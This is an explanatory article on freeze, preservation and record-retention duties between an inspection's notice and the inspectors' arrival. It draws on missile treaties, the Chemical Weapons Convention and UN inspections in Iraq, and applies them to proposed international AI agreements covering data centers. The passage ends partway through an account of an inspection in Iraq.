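# Freezing Activity and Preserving Records Once an Inspection Is Requested

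## What is a freeze duty, and why would an inspection need one?

Inspectors can only find what is still at the site when they arrive. The party under inspection often knows about the visit in advance, so treaties, courts and competition authorities impose duties for the time between notice and inspection, such as keeping missiles where they are, recording every truck that leaves, or no longer deleting e-mail. Strictly, a freeze is a duty to stop specified movement or activity from a set moment, while related duties protect records. Most experience with these duties comes from arms control, lawsuits and cartel investigations, but researchers drafting possible agreements on artificial intelligence now face the same problem at data centers.

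Suppose a government has 24 hours' notice that foreign inspectors will visit a named site. It could remove quite a lot from a missile base, since mobile launchers can be driven away. At a chemical plant, trucks could take the drums and shells within hours, but the pipework would stay, probably with traces of the agent in it. For that sort of reason, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows inspectors to take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent. Nobody could clear a large data center in a day, but the most valuable thing in it could be gone within hours.

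An AI data center is a hall of computers in racks, with heavy power and cooling equipment. The computers hold accelerators, chips such as GPUs that are built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. During training, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the training state from which the run can resume. The machines also keep logs of which jobs ran on which chips, when, and on whose account. Deleting a log takes seconds. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

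An operator can also physically remove a small cluster. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race toward superintelligence, would ban groups of more than sixteen high-end chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers, which a van can carry.

An inspection of a data center may depend more on its logs than on its hardware, because inspectors would mostly want to know what the hardware had been used for. A rack of idle accelerators looks the same whether it trained a forbidden model last month or predicted protein structures. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think that inspectors could judge the size of a data center by visiting it, but would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorized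 training run. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) write that sarin has no civilian purpose, whereas the same computing cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Finding a cluster is therefore much weaker evidence of a violation than finding sarin would be.

### From notice to arrival

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, made at another party's request. The standard example is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which lets any member state request an inspection of "any facility or location" in another member's territory. Routine inspections mostly go to places the inspected state has declared, but a challenge inspection can go to a place it has never mentioned.

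Notice here means the moment when the inspected party learns which site the inspectors will visit. Knowing only that a team is coming is less useful to a cheat, who must then guess which site to clean out. Transit time is the time inspectors take to travel to the site, including the leg from the point of entry, the airport or border post where they enter the country. The notice-to-arrival window runs from notice until the inspectors reach the site.

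The window can differ greatly from the transit time because it depends on when the team names the site. If a team needs 10 hours to fly in and 6 more to drive to the site, the window is 16 hours when it names the site at takeoff, but only 6 when it names the site after landing. If the rules require a day's warning before takeoff, the window is 40 hours. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, so the window is at least that long however fast the team travels.

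Some evidence is still at risk after inspectors arrive. From the gate, they can see a truck but not someone wiping a disk on the second floor, and talks over how far they may go inside can last for days. For records, the interval that matters runs from notice to access, and it can be much longer than the window.

One way to protect the evidence is to shorten the window, and the most extreme way to do that is to station inspectors at the site permanently. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This is called exit monitoring, which means recording or checking what leaves a site across its perimeter. According to Scher and colleagues,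 the inspectors could weigh and scan the vehicles but not go inside the trucks or the factory. Even so, for anything as large as a missile, the window at Votkinsk was zero. But both governments knew where Votkinsk was. Inspectors can't be stationed at an undeclared site, and such sites are a large part of the reason for having challenge inspections.

The other way is to leave the window as long as it is and restrict what may happen during it. A restriction takes effect as soon as notice arrives, while the inspectors are still preparing to travel, and it applies to secret sites as well as declared ones. But the suspected party has to carry it out, and for some hours there may be no independent observer within a thousand kilometers. An innocent government loses perhaps a day's work by complying, while a guilty one will weigh the penalty for breaking the freeze against the penalty for what the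 inspectors would otherwise find.

A freeze would be a convenient substitute for getting inspectors to a site quickly, since distances are long and few governments like having foreign inspectors permanently stationed on their territory. Whether it could work as one depends largely on whether outsiders could tell that someone had broken the freeze, and on how much evidence would survive a determined attempt to remove it. A middle view is that a freeze can supplement speed but not replace it, because a freeze of a few hours imposes little burden and leaves little time for cheating, but both the burden and the opportunity to cheat grow with every hour the inspectors spend travelling.

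### Freeze, preservation and standing retention

People use "freeze" loosely for three duties that work differently.

A freeze proper restricts what people and machines do. For example, it may bar vehicles from leaving, launchers from moving, or new training jobs from starting after noon. A preservation duty forbids the party from deleting, altering or discarding existing records from a set moment. Companies call this a litigation hold, and suspend routine deletion once they expect a lawsuit or an investigation. Standing retention is a duty to keep specified records at all times, whether or not anyone has asked for them.

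An invented case shows how much these differ. A data center's software automatically deletes job logs after 30 days. On June 1, another state requests an inspection because it suspects a forbidden training run that lasted from April 20 to May 10. The software has already deleted the logs of the first 12 days, without anyone intending to hide them. The logs of the last nine days still exist, but the software will erase another day's worth every night. A freeze on vehicles leaving the site saves none of them, because they can be deleted without leaving the site. A preservation duty that starts on June 1 saves the remaining nine days of logs if the operator remembers to switch off the deletion and is willing to do so. A standing duty to keep logs for a year would have saved the logs of all 21 days.

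Standing retention is thus the only one of these duties that does not depend on a quick and honest reaction to the notice. Under it, a missing log is already a breach, whereas under a duty that began on June 1, an accuser must first show that the log still existed on that date. Its drawbacks are that the operator must pay for storage every day, even in years when nobody suspects anything, and that a would-be violator knows well in advance which records it will have to falsify. Even perfect logs would not stop anyone from moving the chips off the site, so an inspected site might well need all three duties.

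### The five parts of a duty

Each of these duties has five parts, and two regimes described as "freezing" a site can differ on all five. A draft AI agreement is a useful example, partly because its gaps are easy to see. Only drafts are available, since no AI treaty with challenge inspections is in force as of early December 2026.

The Council of Europe's convention is the nearest thing to a binding global AI treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not opening suspected sites to inspectors. It is also not in force, because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists twenty-one signatories and only one ratification, by the European Union on May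 15, 2026 (date from Council of Europe, 2026).

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for talks about risks and benefits and for a channel to communicate about incidents, but not for inspections. In November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist.

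Their clause on challenge inspections is short. Once the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the country concerned must grant access to the site within 24 hours. In the meantime other parties may keep the site under surveillance, and officials may inspect people and vehicles that leave it. The five parts look like this:

1. What triggers the duty. In the draft, it is the council's call, which requires consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China. If either were the suspect, it could hear the accusation and argue about it before the 24 hours began, and it could also just say no. Another version of the clause, If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, asks only for a majority. Chemical weapons inspections have the opposite default: a member's request goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council reject it, as *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*,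 a law journal article, explains. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would add automatic triggers, based on anomalies in computing data, because states have tended not to demand challenge inspections of a violator with a great power behind it.

2. What the duty covers. The draft clause covers exits, and even there it permits a check without forbidding anyone to leave. It contains no duty to keep data or records and does not mention network traffic. A separate paragraph bans deliberate concealment from "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites and other sensors, but a deleted log was never visible from orbit. On one point the draft is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts departing staff and their private cars from inspection. That exemption does little harm when the contraband is an artillery shell. It would be ruinous when the contraband fits in a pocket.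 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that parties jointly monitor the gates of data centers, chiefly to prevent the theft of chips, and adds that joint monitoring of network traffic may also be desirable, since weights can leave that way.

3. How long the duty lasts. The draft's right to check exits covers the hours before access, and the clause is silent about what happens afterwards. A freeze that ends when the inspectors walk in leaves the rest of the visit unprotected, and at a site with several buildings the rest of the visit may be long. Exit monitoring at a chemical site may go on for the whole inspection, provided that it does not unreasonably hamper normal work there.

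4. Who watches compliance. In the draft it is "officials from a Party", who would have to be near the site already, or arrive well ahead of the inspectors, for the right to be of any use. Another possibility is to have the inspected party record its own traffic, which is quick and not very reassuring. Equipment can also do some of the watching. Scher and colleagues cite figures from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons: more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Security cameras are already standard in data centers, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes, and could help to show that nobody has tampered with the chips or diverted them. But the cameras there now belong to the operator, and at an undeclared site any footage would belong to the suspect.

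5. What follows a breach. The draft clause attaches no consequence to emptying a site during the 24 hours, and leaves complaints to a general article on disputes. Other legal systems use fines, or an adverse inference, which is a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. This part probably decides what the guilty government does at noon. If an empty hall costs it less than a full one would, it has every reason to start loading the van.

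## How did missile treaties stop movement while inspectors travelled?

Between 1987 and 2010, the United States signed three treaties with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, that froze movement at missile bases while inspectors travelled. The freeze, which the treaties call "pre-inspection restrictions", covered objects too big to fit in a van, at sites both governments had already listed. Each treaty also set a deadline for getting inspectors to the site, so none of them tested a freeze without a deadline.

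### Nine hours to Rechitsa

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and gave both sides three years to destroy the ones they had. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* describes the first American inspection, which took place at an SS-20 missile base at Rechitsa in what is now Belarus. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) reproduces the inspection protocol, which contains the rules for each step.

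At least 16 hours before landing, the inspecting side had to send a message saying who was coming, which point of entry they would use and when they would name the site, but not which site it was. The Soviets could narrow down their list of 130 sites a little, because a team had to use the point of entry nearest to the site. A team bound for the east of the country would have landed at Ulan-Ude rather than Moscow.

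Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Kelley's team landed in Moscow on the morning of July 1, 1988. The protocol required Kelley to wait at least four hours before naming a site to inspect. He had up to 48 hours to name one in this first round of inspections, which checked each side's opening inventory. The limit in later inspections was 24 hours. The team's arrival time at Rechitsa suggests that Kelley named it after about six in the evening.

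The base then had one hour to stop removing any missiles, missile stages, launchers and support equipment that the treaty covered, and the Soviets had nine hours to bring the team to the site. They flew the Americans to Byelorussia, put them on a bus and met the deadline. The freeze ended when the team reached the base at about three in the morning. The base commander then briefed them for about an hour, giving them safety instructions, the exact number of treaty items on the base and a diagram of where they were. The inspection started at 4:01 a.m. From then on, the inspectors could patrol the perimeter, stand at the exits and check any departing vehicle that could carry a treaty item. They finished in about eight of the 24 hours allowed.

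So the base had to enforce the rule itself for about eight hours, at night, before the Americans could watch the gates. The rule still let staff, mail, kitchen deliveries and missiles not covered by the treaty leave, which probably made it easier for the two armies to accept.

It also had gaps. A launcher with its engine running could legally leave during the first hour. The freeze ended when the inspectors arrived, but their right to guard the exits applied only "for the duration of the inspection", which began after the briefing. On paper, a host could have emptied a shed during the safety briefing, though this would have been risky with foreign officers already on the base. The larger gap was that nobody from the other side could look inside a closed truck before the inspectors arrived, so they could not tell an empty truck, which could lawfully leave, from one carrying an SS-20 stage,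 which could not.

### START I and the closed truck

START I, which the two governments signed in July 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons instead of banning them. Bases full of legal missiles would keep operating, and inspectors would mostly check that the numbers were right. Section VII, paragraph 6, of its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* kept the one-hour deadline for starting the freeze but widened the freeze to cover much more. Besides missiles, first stages, mobile launchers and support equipment, the host had to keep in place any container, launch canister, closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hide a treaty item.

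"Large enough" meant that every measured dimension was at least 97 percent of the item's corresponding dimension. A crate as long as a missile stage but much too narrow for it could leave. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, an American commentary on the text, compares this to using templates. If one item is short and wide and another is long and thin, inspectors have to check the crate against both.

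The Americans and Soviets negotiated over which templates to use. The Americans wanted to catch crates that could hold a bare solid-fuel rocket motor, since someone could ship motors to a secret assembly site. The Soviets accepted this but said that, for political reasons, they could not write it into the treaty. The text therefore refers to an "agreed percentage" of the length of a missile's first stage without giving the percentage.

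I think the wider rule matters mainly for what an outsider can prove.

Under the INF rule, a satellite photograph of a long closed truck leaving the gate could not prove a breach, because the truck might have been empty. Under START, the truck's departure was itself a breach. This meant that even an innocent base could not send out a large crate until the inspectors had arrived and finished their briefing. Because the freeze lasted until the end of the briefing, it also closed the gap during the safety talk.

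There were exemptions. Some bases consisted of separate areas joined by public or military roads, and a vehicle already on such a road when the freeze began was exempt until it entered one of the areas. Bombers of the types stationed at an air base had to stay, but test bombers could leave. Either side could also temporarily exempt an air base from routine inspections. The United States had insisted on this because it used the same bombers in conventional wars, such as the Gulf War, and did not want an inspection to interrupt preparations for one.

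START kept the nine-hour limit for bringing inspectors to a site, except for routine inspections at bases for road-mobile missiles, where the host had 24 hours. Some of a base's launchers might be out in the countryside, so inspectors would have learned little if the base had simply been frozen as it stood. The protocol therefore required the launchers to return to their "restricted areas", the small zones where they were normally kept, within 24 hours of the base being named for inspection. Launchers were exempt if they were under maintenance, moving to another base or stuck for reasons beyond the host's control. The inspectors did not need to arrive before that deadline.

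Once there, the inspectors chose one restricted area to inspect, and the host had up to five hours to take them to it, or eight if it was at least 100 kilometers away. The freeze in that area lasted until they arrived. Together, the 24 hours, the one-hour briefing and the eight-hour drive could mean that a distant area had to stay frozen from hour 1 to hour 33. The inspectors still had an element of surprise, because the host did not learn which area they would choose until every restricted area had been frozen for most of a day.

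### New START gives the host a day

New START followed in 2010. Inspectors now had to name the site within four hours of landing, and the freeze again began within an hour of the naming. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the freeze restricted the movement of missiles, anything large enough to hide one, and missile submarines. It also restricted opening silo doors and launcher hatches, and working on missile warheads and bomber weapons.

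Those last restrictions probably reflect a change in how warheads were counted. START I had assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many an individual missile carried. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile. A crew could change that number without anything large leaving the base, so stopping vehicles at the gate would no longer have been enough.

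The treaty gave hosts 24 hours to deliver the inspectors to any site. According to the American analysis, this allowed for safe transport and would reduce late arrivals caused by weather or transport problems. The previous limit of nine hours had evidently been hard to meet. But the change meant that an ordinary base might have to enforce its own freeze on movement for 23 hours before anyone arrived, nearly three times as long as before.

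New START gave inspectors a partial remedy when many of a base's weapons were away. Before the team left the point of entry, the host had to say how many deployed weapons were at the chosen base. If fewer than half of the base's intercontinental missiles were there, the team could pick another site or go home without using up one of its yearly inspections. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine missiles and 70 percent for bombers.

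### How could anyone tell?

With no foreign observer yet at the gate, what made a breach risky was the amount that the other side already knew.

Harahan writes that before the first INF inspections, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, and the United States declared 846 missiles and 289 launchers, each at a stated location. Under New START, the host had to report what was at the base when the freeze began, so the freeze also set the time for which the inventory had to be accurate. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* required a permanent unique identifier on every long-range missile and heavy bomber, which inspectors could compare with the shared database. It also required scale diagrams of each site showing its boundaries, its road and rail exits, and the buildings intended for missiles.

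Checking the inventory is a poor way to detect the breach that matters, the removal of an undeclared missile during the freeze. Suppose a base has declared ten missiles but secretly keeps eleven. If the commander sends the undeclared one away, the inspectors will find exactly ten, with the right identifiers. They would find nine and ask about the missing one if a declared missile had been sent away, but a cheat would have little reason to do that.

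Catching the eleventh missile depends more on seeing it leave. Satellites could help, since a missile transporter is large and the START rules made any closed vehicle of that size suspect. New START required 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, partly to help each side follow missile movements by satellite. Announcing legal movements makes an unannounced one easier to spot. But satellites pass over at intervals and ordinary cameras cannot see through cloud, so a host might well get one truck out unseen.

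If the missile were then moved to another listed site, it would again exceed the declared count and inspectors might go there next, but they could not follow it to an unlisted site. Even START's "suspect-site inspections" went only to facilities on an agreed list, so these treaties offer no experience of freezing a place that the host had never declared.

Inspectors also have to be able to identify the missiles they count. The Soviet SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed, travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that a canister might conceal a banned SS-20. Because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, inspectors could measure the neutrons coming through the canister and compare them with earlier readings from known missiles. If the results differed by more than 50 percent, the host had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister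 at random and have it opened.

### What happened in practice

Each side carried out its full quota of 60 short-notice INF inspections between June 1988 and June 1991. Harahan's account of the first American inspections mentions no dispute over the freeze. If escorts could not settle an inspector's question about an object, they took Polaroid photographs of it, and each side kept a copy. The governments could then take the matter to a joint commission in Geneva. Around the turn of 1989, after about 150 inspections, General Roland Lajoie, the head of the American inspection agency, told a Latvian newspaper that the treaty was being fulfilled "irreproachably".

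This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Harahan was writing the agency's official history, Lajoie was talking to a Soviet reporter, and a launcher that slipped out unseen would not appear in either man's account. Both governments also wanted the treaty to work and were destroying the missiles that a cheat would have had to hide. If few launchers went missing, that may be because the bases obeyed the freeze or because the eight-hour transport deadline left little time to move them, and the record does not show which.

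The serious breakdown was over whether to admit inspectors at all. New START entered into force in February 2011, and the United States and Russia extended it by five years in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Russia blocked inspections in August 2022 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2024). The United States found Russia in violation in January 2023, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. The inspection rights lapsed when the extension ended in February 2026. By then the freeze had gone unused for years, because it began only after an inspection team had landed and named a site.

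## What must a state do once a chemical weapons challenge is made?

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a state accused of hiding chemical weapons at a secret site to record the vehicles that leave, but not to freeze anything. The duty to record may not begin until a full day after notice, and the inspectors may then have to wait four more days to get inside. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* reproduces the timetable from Part X of the Convention's Verification Annex.

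### Five days from notice to access

The accuser sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that employs the inspectors. The request must include the country, the point of entry, the type and size of the site and the suspected violation. The accuser can withhold the site's location until the OPCW needs it to give the accused state its 12 hours' notice, so the accused state does not necessarily get more warning when inspectors have to travel further.

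This secrecy may not help much, because a guilty government that learned of the request would already know which site to clean. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarizes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary case. They expected the accused government to hear of the request early, because all 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council receive a copy.

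For an undeclared site, the deadlines on minimum notice are as follows.

| Hours after notice | What happens, at the latest |
|---|---|
| 12 | The team lands at the point of entry |
| 24 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The state accepts the accuser's perimeter or proposes another |
| 48 | The team reaches the perimeter and takes over the exits |
| 120 | The state lets the team inside |
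| 204 | The inspection ends, unless the state agrees to extend it |

If the OPCW gives more than 12 hours' notice, every later figure grows by the same amount.

The perimeter is the line around the area that the team will inspect. The accused state can propose a different line from the accuser's as long as it encloses the whole of the accuser's area. If the two sides cannot agree, they may continue negotiating at the site for 72 hours, after which the accused state's line prevails. The workshop participants thought a state might propose a larger area to keep inspectors farther from the suspicious buildings and to have more places to hide whatever it has removed from them.

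The state must let inspectors into most kinds of declared facility within 39 hours of notice, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production*, an official American commentary. It has three times as long to let them into an undeclared plant, where a state that is cheating is more likely to be making weapons.

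The state must give access "as soon as possible", and no later than 108 hours after the inspection team lands. Governments disagree about whether a state may always use all of that time. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense considered the 108 hours an absolute right.

The accused country in the workshop's imaginary case took all the time available. It received notice at 4 a.m. on a Tuesday, and four inspectors landed 13 hours later. The rest of the team was coming on commercial flights with few free seats, because the OPCW had found it too expensive to buy or charter aircraft. Officials kept the first four near the airport while waiting for the others to arrive and examining the team's equipment. The team reached the site 33 hours after the first landing and got inside on Sunday morning, 121 hours after notice. Because the case is invented, it doesn't show how often governments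 would behave this way, but the rules arguably allow every step.

### Watching the gates

By hour 24, the state must be collecting information on vehicles leaving by every exit, including aircraft and boats. Traffic logs, photographs or video are enough. The state may also choose to use chemical detectors supplied by the inspectors, or to let a few inspectors go ahead of the others and do the recording themselves.

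The state also does not have to stop anyone from leaving. Under START I, a large closed truck could not leave a missile base during the freeze. After a chemical weapons challenge, such a truck may leave, and the state only has to record its exit if it leaves at hour 24 or later.

According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the rule is meant to record, and possibly discourage, attempts to remove evidence before the team arrives. Tucker reports that the OPCW considered self-recording "utterly lacking in credibility". That may be slightly too harsh. If a satellite photographed six trucks at the gate and the state's log shows five, the state would have to explain the difference. But this check works only for vehicles that someone else happened to see after the log began.

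From hour 48 at the latest, inspectors can film the exits themselves and walk the rest of the perimeter under escort. They can also inspect departing vehicles, but only under managed access, which is negotiated so that the inspected state can protect secrets unrelated to the suspicion. Departing staff and their own cars are exempt from inspection. The American commentary extends this exemption to privately owned small trucks and recreational vehicles, which could carry bulky items.

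One trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant coincided with a change of shift. Dozens of vehicles drove out, too many for the inspectors to check, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. That was a reasonable way to look for bulk chemicals, but it would have missed a box of production records in a car.

Work at the site can continue throughout, since exit monitoring may not unreasonably hamper it. Part X neither requires the plant to stop a production run nor forbids it from flushing its pipes.

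### What happens to the records?

Part X does not require the state to preserve records. The state must brief inspectors on which records are available before they go in, but this does not protect records destroyed before the briefing.

Paragraph 48 allows the state to take steps that would normally raise concerns under a duty to preserve records. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, it may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off data displays. These measures do not permit it to destroy anything, and it may not use them to conceal a violation. But an inspector who finds an empty filing cabinet cannot tell whether the missing papers were about chemical weapons.

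The Convention's other rules on records mostly concern access to them. Inspectors on routine visits have a general right to examine documents, which gives a declared plant a reason to keep its records in order. This right is of little use at a plant that the state has never declared. According to the commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, inspectors in a challenge inspection must instead negotiate to examine documents, interview staff, take photographs or take samples inside the perimeter.

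A lawyer might find an implied duty to preserve records in Article IX of the Convention, which obliges the accused state to make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance" (Gade, 2013, *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*). A government that erased its production logs after notice would struggle to claim that it had made such an effort. But this duty does not specify which records the state must preserve, or from when. The inspectors must assess in their report how far the state cooperated, so they could at least note a missing file there.

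The inspectors' best chance may be that a violator fails to destroy all the evidence. Tucker writes that teams need people who can audit production records, log books, overtime sheets, purchase orders and invoices, and a plant manager who destroys the production records may overlook the overtime sheets. Inspectors were in a weaker position with deleted computer files. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit forensic computing experts, and the inspected state could limit access to computerized records anyway.

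### Why governments accepted such weak rules

The United States had proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1984, early in the negotiations. In *On-site Inspections and Verification* (1999), a journal issue from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Leslie-Anne Levy still describes "anywhere, anytime" as the foundation of the finished scheme. "Anywhere" is fair, since this agreement, unlike some earlier ones, does not let the inspected state refuse and is not limited to declared sites, but a wait of 120 hours is hard to reconcile with "anytime".

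Every government that wanted to inspect others also had to expect inspections at home. Levy recalls opponents warning that rivals would go on "fishing expeditions" for companies' secrets. A right to enter any location would also cover military laboratories and nuclear weapons plants. Levy describes managed access as the way to reconcile these worries with the inspectors' need to resolve a suspicion.

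Much of the weakness of exit monitoring comes from American constitutional law. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the US government needs a warrant to bring inspectors into a private plant if the owner refuses. According to commentary on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the exit rule respects the amendment because the state only has to monitor traffic, not stop or search it. American negotiators also insisted that inspectors may inspect "vehicular traffic" rather than "vehicles", so that nobody could claim a right to open every truck. Exempting staff and private cars eased the same concern, as did letting the state redraw the perimeter.

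Some of the delay has more ordinary causes. A government may not own or control the suspected plant, and it may need time to find out who does, get a decent map and drive the team to a remote site.

Governments gave up the right to refuse an inspection, and in exchange they got time and a say in what the inspectors would see. The bargain was probably worth making, since the likely alternative was no right to inspect undeclared sites at all. But constitutional worries about searching cars do not obviously explain the lack of a duty to keep documents, because a state can order a plant to stop shredding without searching anyone.

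### Do chemical traces survive a clean-up?

Weak rules on movement would matter less if chemical traces still revealed what a site had held. The argument is that a crew can remove shells overnight, but some of the agent will have soaked into seals, drains and soil, where it breaks down into compounds that can still be traced to it.

Recent finds in Syria do not test this argument, because they were weapons and other objects, not residue. The OPCW (2026) reported that in August 2025 chemical weapons experts from the Assad regime had shared information that led to plans to visit a location with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. Because security was uncertain in 2025, the OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed the visit, and the OPCW advised the authorities to safeguard the items where they were. This was in effect a request for a freeze, but the government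 receiving it had replaced the Assad regime and had little reason to protect that regime's secrets. In May 2026, AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors backed by the new authorities had found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

The site probably determines whether traces would survive five days of scrubbing by chemists who know what the inspectors will test for. Residue in a long-used reactor would be hard to remove completely, while a warehouse that held only sealed shells might never have had any.

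Inspectors also have to sample and analyze any traces. They have a firm right to take samples only in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the perimeter. Inside the perimeter, they have to negotiate for each sample. Tucker reports that the OPCW estimated a team could handle only about five to seven samples on site during an inspection: two of soil or wipes, two or three of liquids, and one or two of waste water.

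The state can also insist on limiting what the analysis reveals. The OPCW used "blinding" software, which hides part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, the chemist learns whether the sample contains a Schedule 1 chemical, but not which one or whether the machine is working properly. Schedule 1 is the Convention's list of substances with little use except as weapons. The software would not report a newly invented agent that is on none of the Convention's lists, so the team would need to send the sample to an outside laboratory, and the state would have to agree to that too.

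In the workshop's imaginary case, officials refused to let the team sample some drums of what looked like chemical waste and offered effluent from the treatment plant instead. The effluent was clean, but the inspectors left with their suspicions unresolved, and the accused government demanded damages.

### A procedure that nobody has used

Gade, a former OPCW inspector, wrote in 2013 that no state had requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 16 years, and no request appears to have become public since. The OPCW still prepares for one, and in July 2025 its Director-General issued a note on the organization's readiness (OPCW, 2025).

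By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser requested an inspection. These accusations make it hard to believe Gade's explanation that the lack of requests reflects trust between member states. After the chemical attack on Douma in Syria in April 2018, a coalition led by the United States bombed suspected sites within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead.

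Tucker suggests that governments hesitate to request inspections because they want to protect their intelligence sources and fear a retaliatory request. The council's power to block abusive requests is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since 31 of its 41 members would have to vote to stop an inspection.

The limited experience with these inspections comes from exercises. By 2002 at least eight countries had held trial inspections, generally with teams of about ten, although a large site might need several times as many people. The British concluded from theirs that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. In a Brazilian exercise, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. A British exercise in February 1998 showed that inspectors needed more practice with their equipment in the field,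 according to Levy's article for UNIDIR.

These lessons are mainly about access and logistics, and include little about how much a determined host could remove during the first day. To shorten the time without independent observers, the workshop suggested that the OPCW could send a small advance team, with one inspector for each entrance and one spare, to watch the gates while their colleagues are still travelling. But the accused state could insist that the advance team wait at the point of entry until everyone else has landed.

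## What happened when Iraq moved evidence ahead of UN inspectors?

Nobody has yet tested the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on a government with something to hide. The closest test was in Iraq, where UN inspectors worked from 1991 to 1998 and again in 2002 and 2003, with much stronger rights than the Convention gives inspectors.

Those rights came from the cease-fire after a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The UN Security Council made the cease-fire conditional on Iraq giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took on the rest. Their teams could inspect any site without notice, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Tucker (1996) explains these rights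 in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, drawing partly on his time as an inspector in Iraq.

### The back gate at Falluja

At first the IAEA gave notice anyway, as it always had. David Kay, an American who led several of its teams, recalls in *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin, 2000) that the agency's head, Hans Blix, wanted Iraq to have at least 24 hours' warning of each site, and 48 if possible.

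The first inspection team, in May 1991, found little. But an American analyst noticed in satellite photographs that the Iraqis had buried large objects beside the Tuwaitha nuclear center before the inspectors came, and were digging them up as the inspectors left. The objects were parts of calutrons, machines that use giant magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb.

A second team went to look for the equipment in June, at an army barracks in Abu Ghraib. The United Nations' *Field Coverage* reports that Iraq turned the team away on June 23 and 25, and that the equipment was gone by the time the team was let in on June 26. The American delegate told the Security Council that at one point the inspectors had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment drive in. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991),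 which covers the same debate, also records the French delegate's complaint that four days had been lost, in which Iraq could have removed the traces too.

Kay decided there was no point in naming a site the day before an inspection. Around June 27, after Blix had called half the team home, Kay told the Iraqis that the inspectors would be going "toward" a base they had already visited. The next day Kay's driver made a sudden U-turn across the highway and pulled up at a different base, in Falluja, where American intelligence thought the calutrons now were. The Iraqi escorts drove past and had to turn around.

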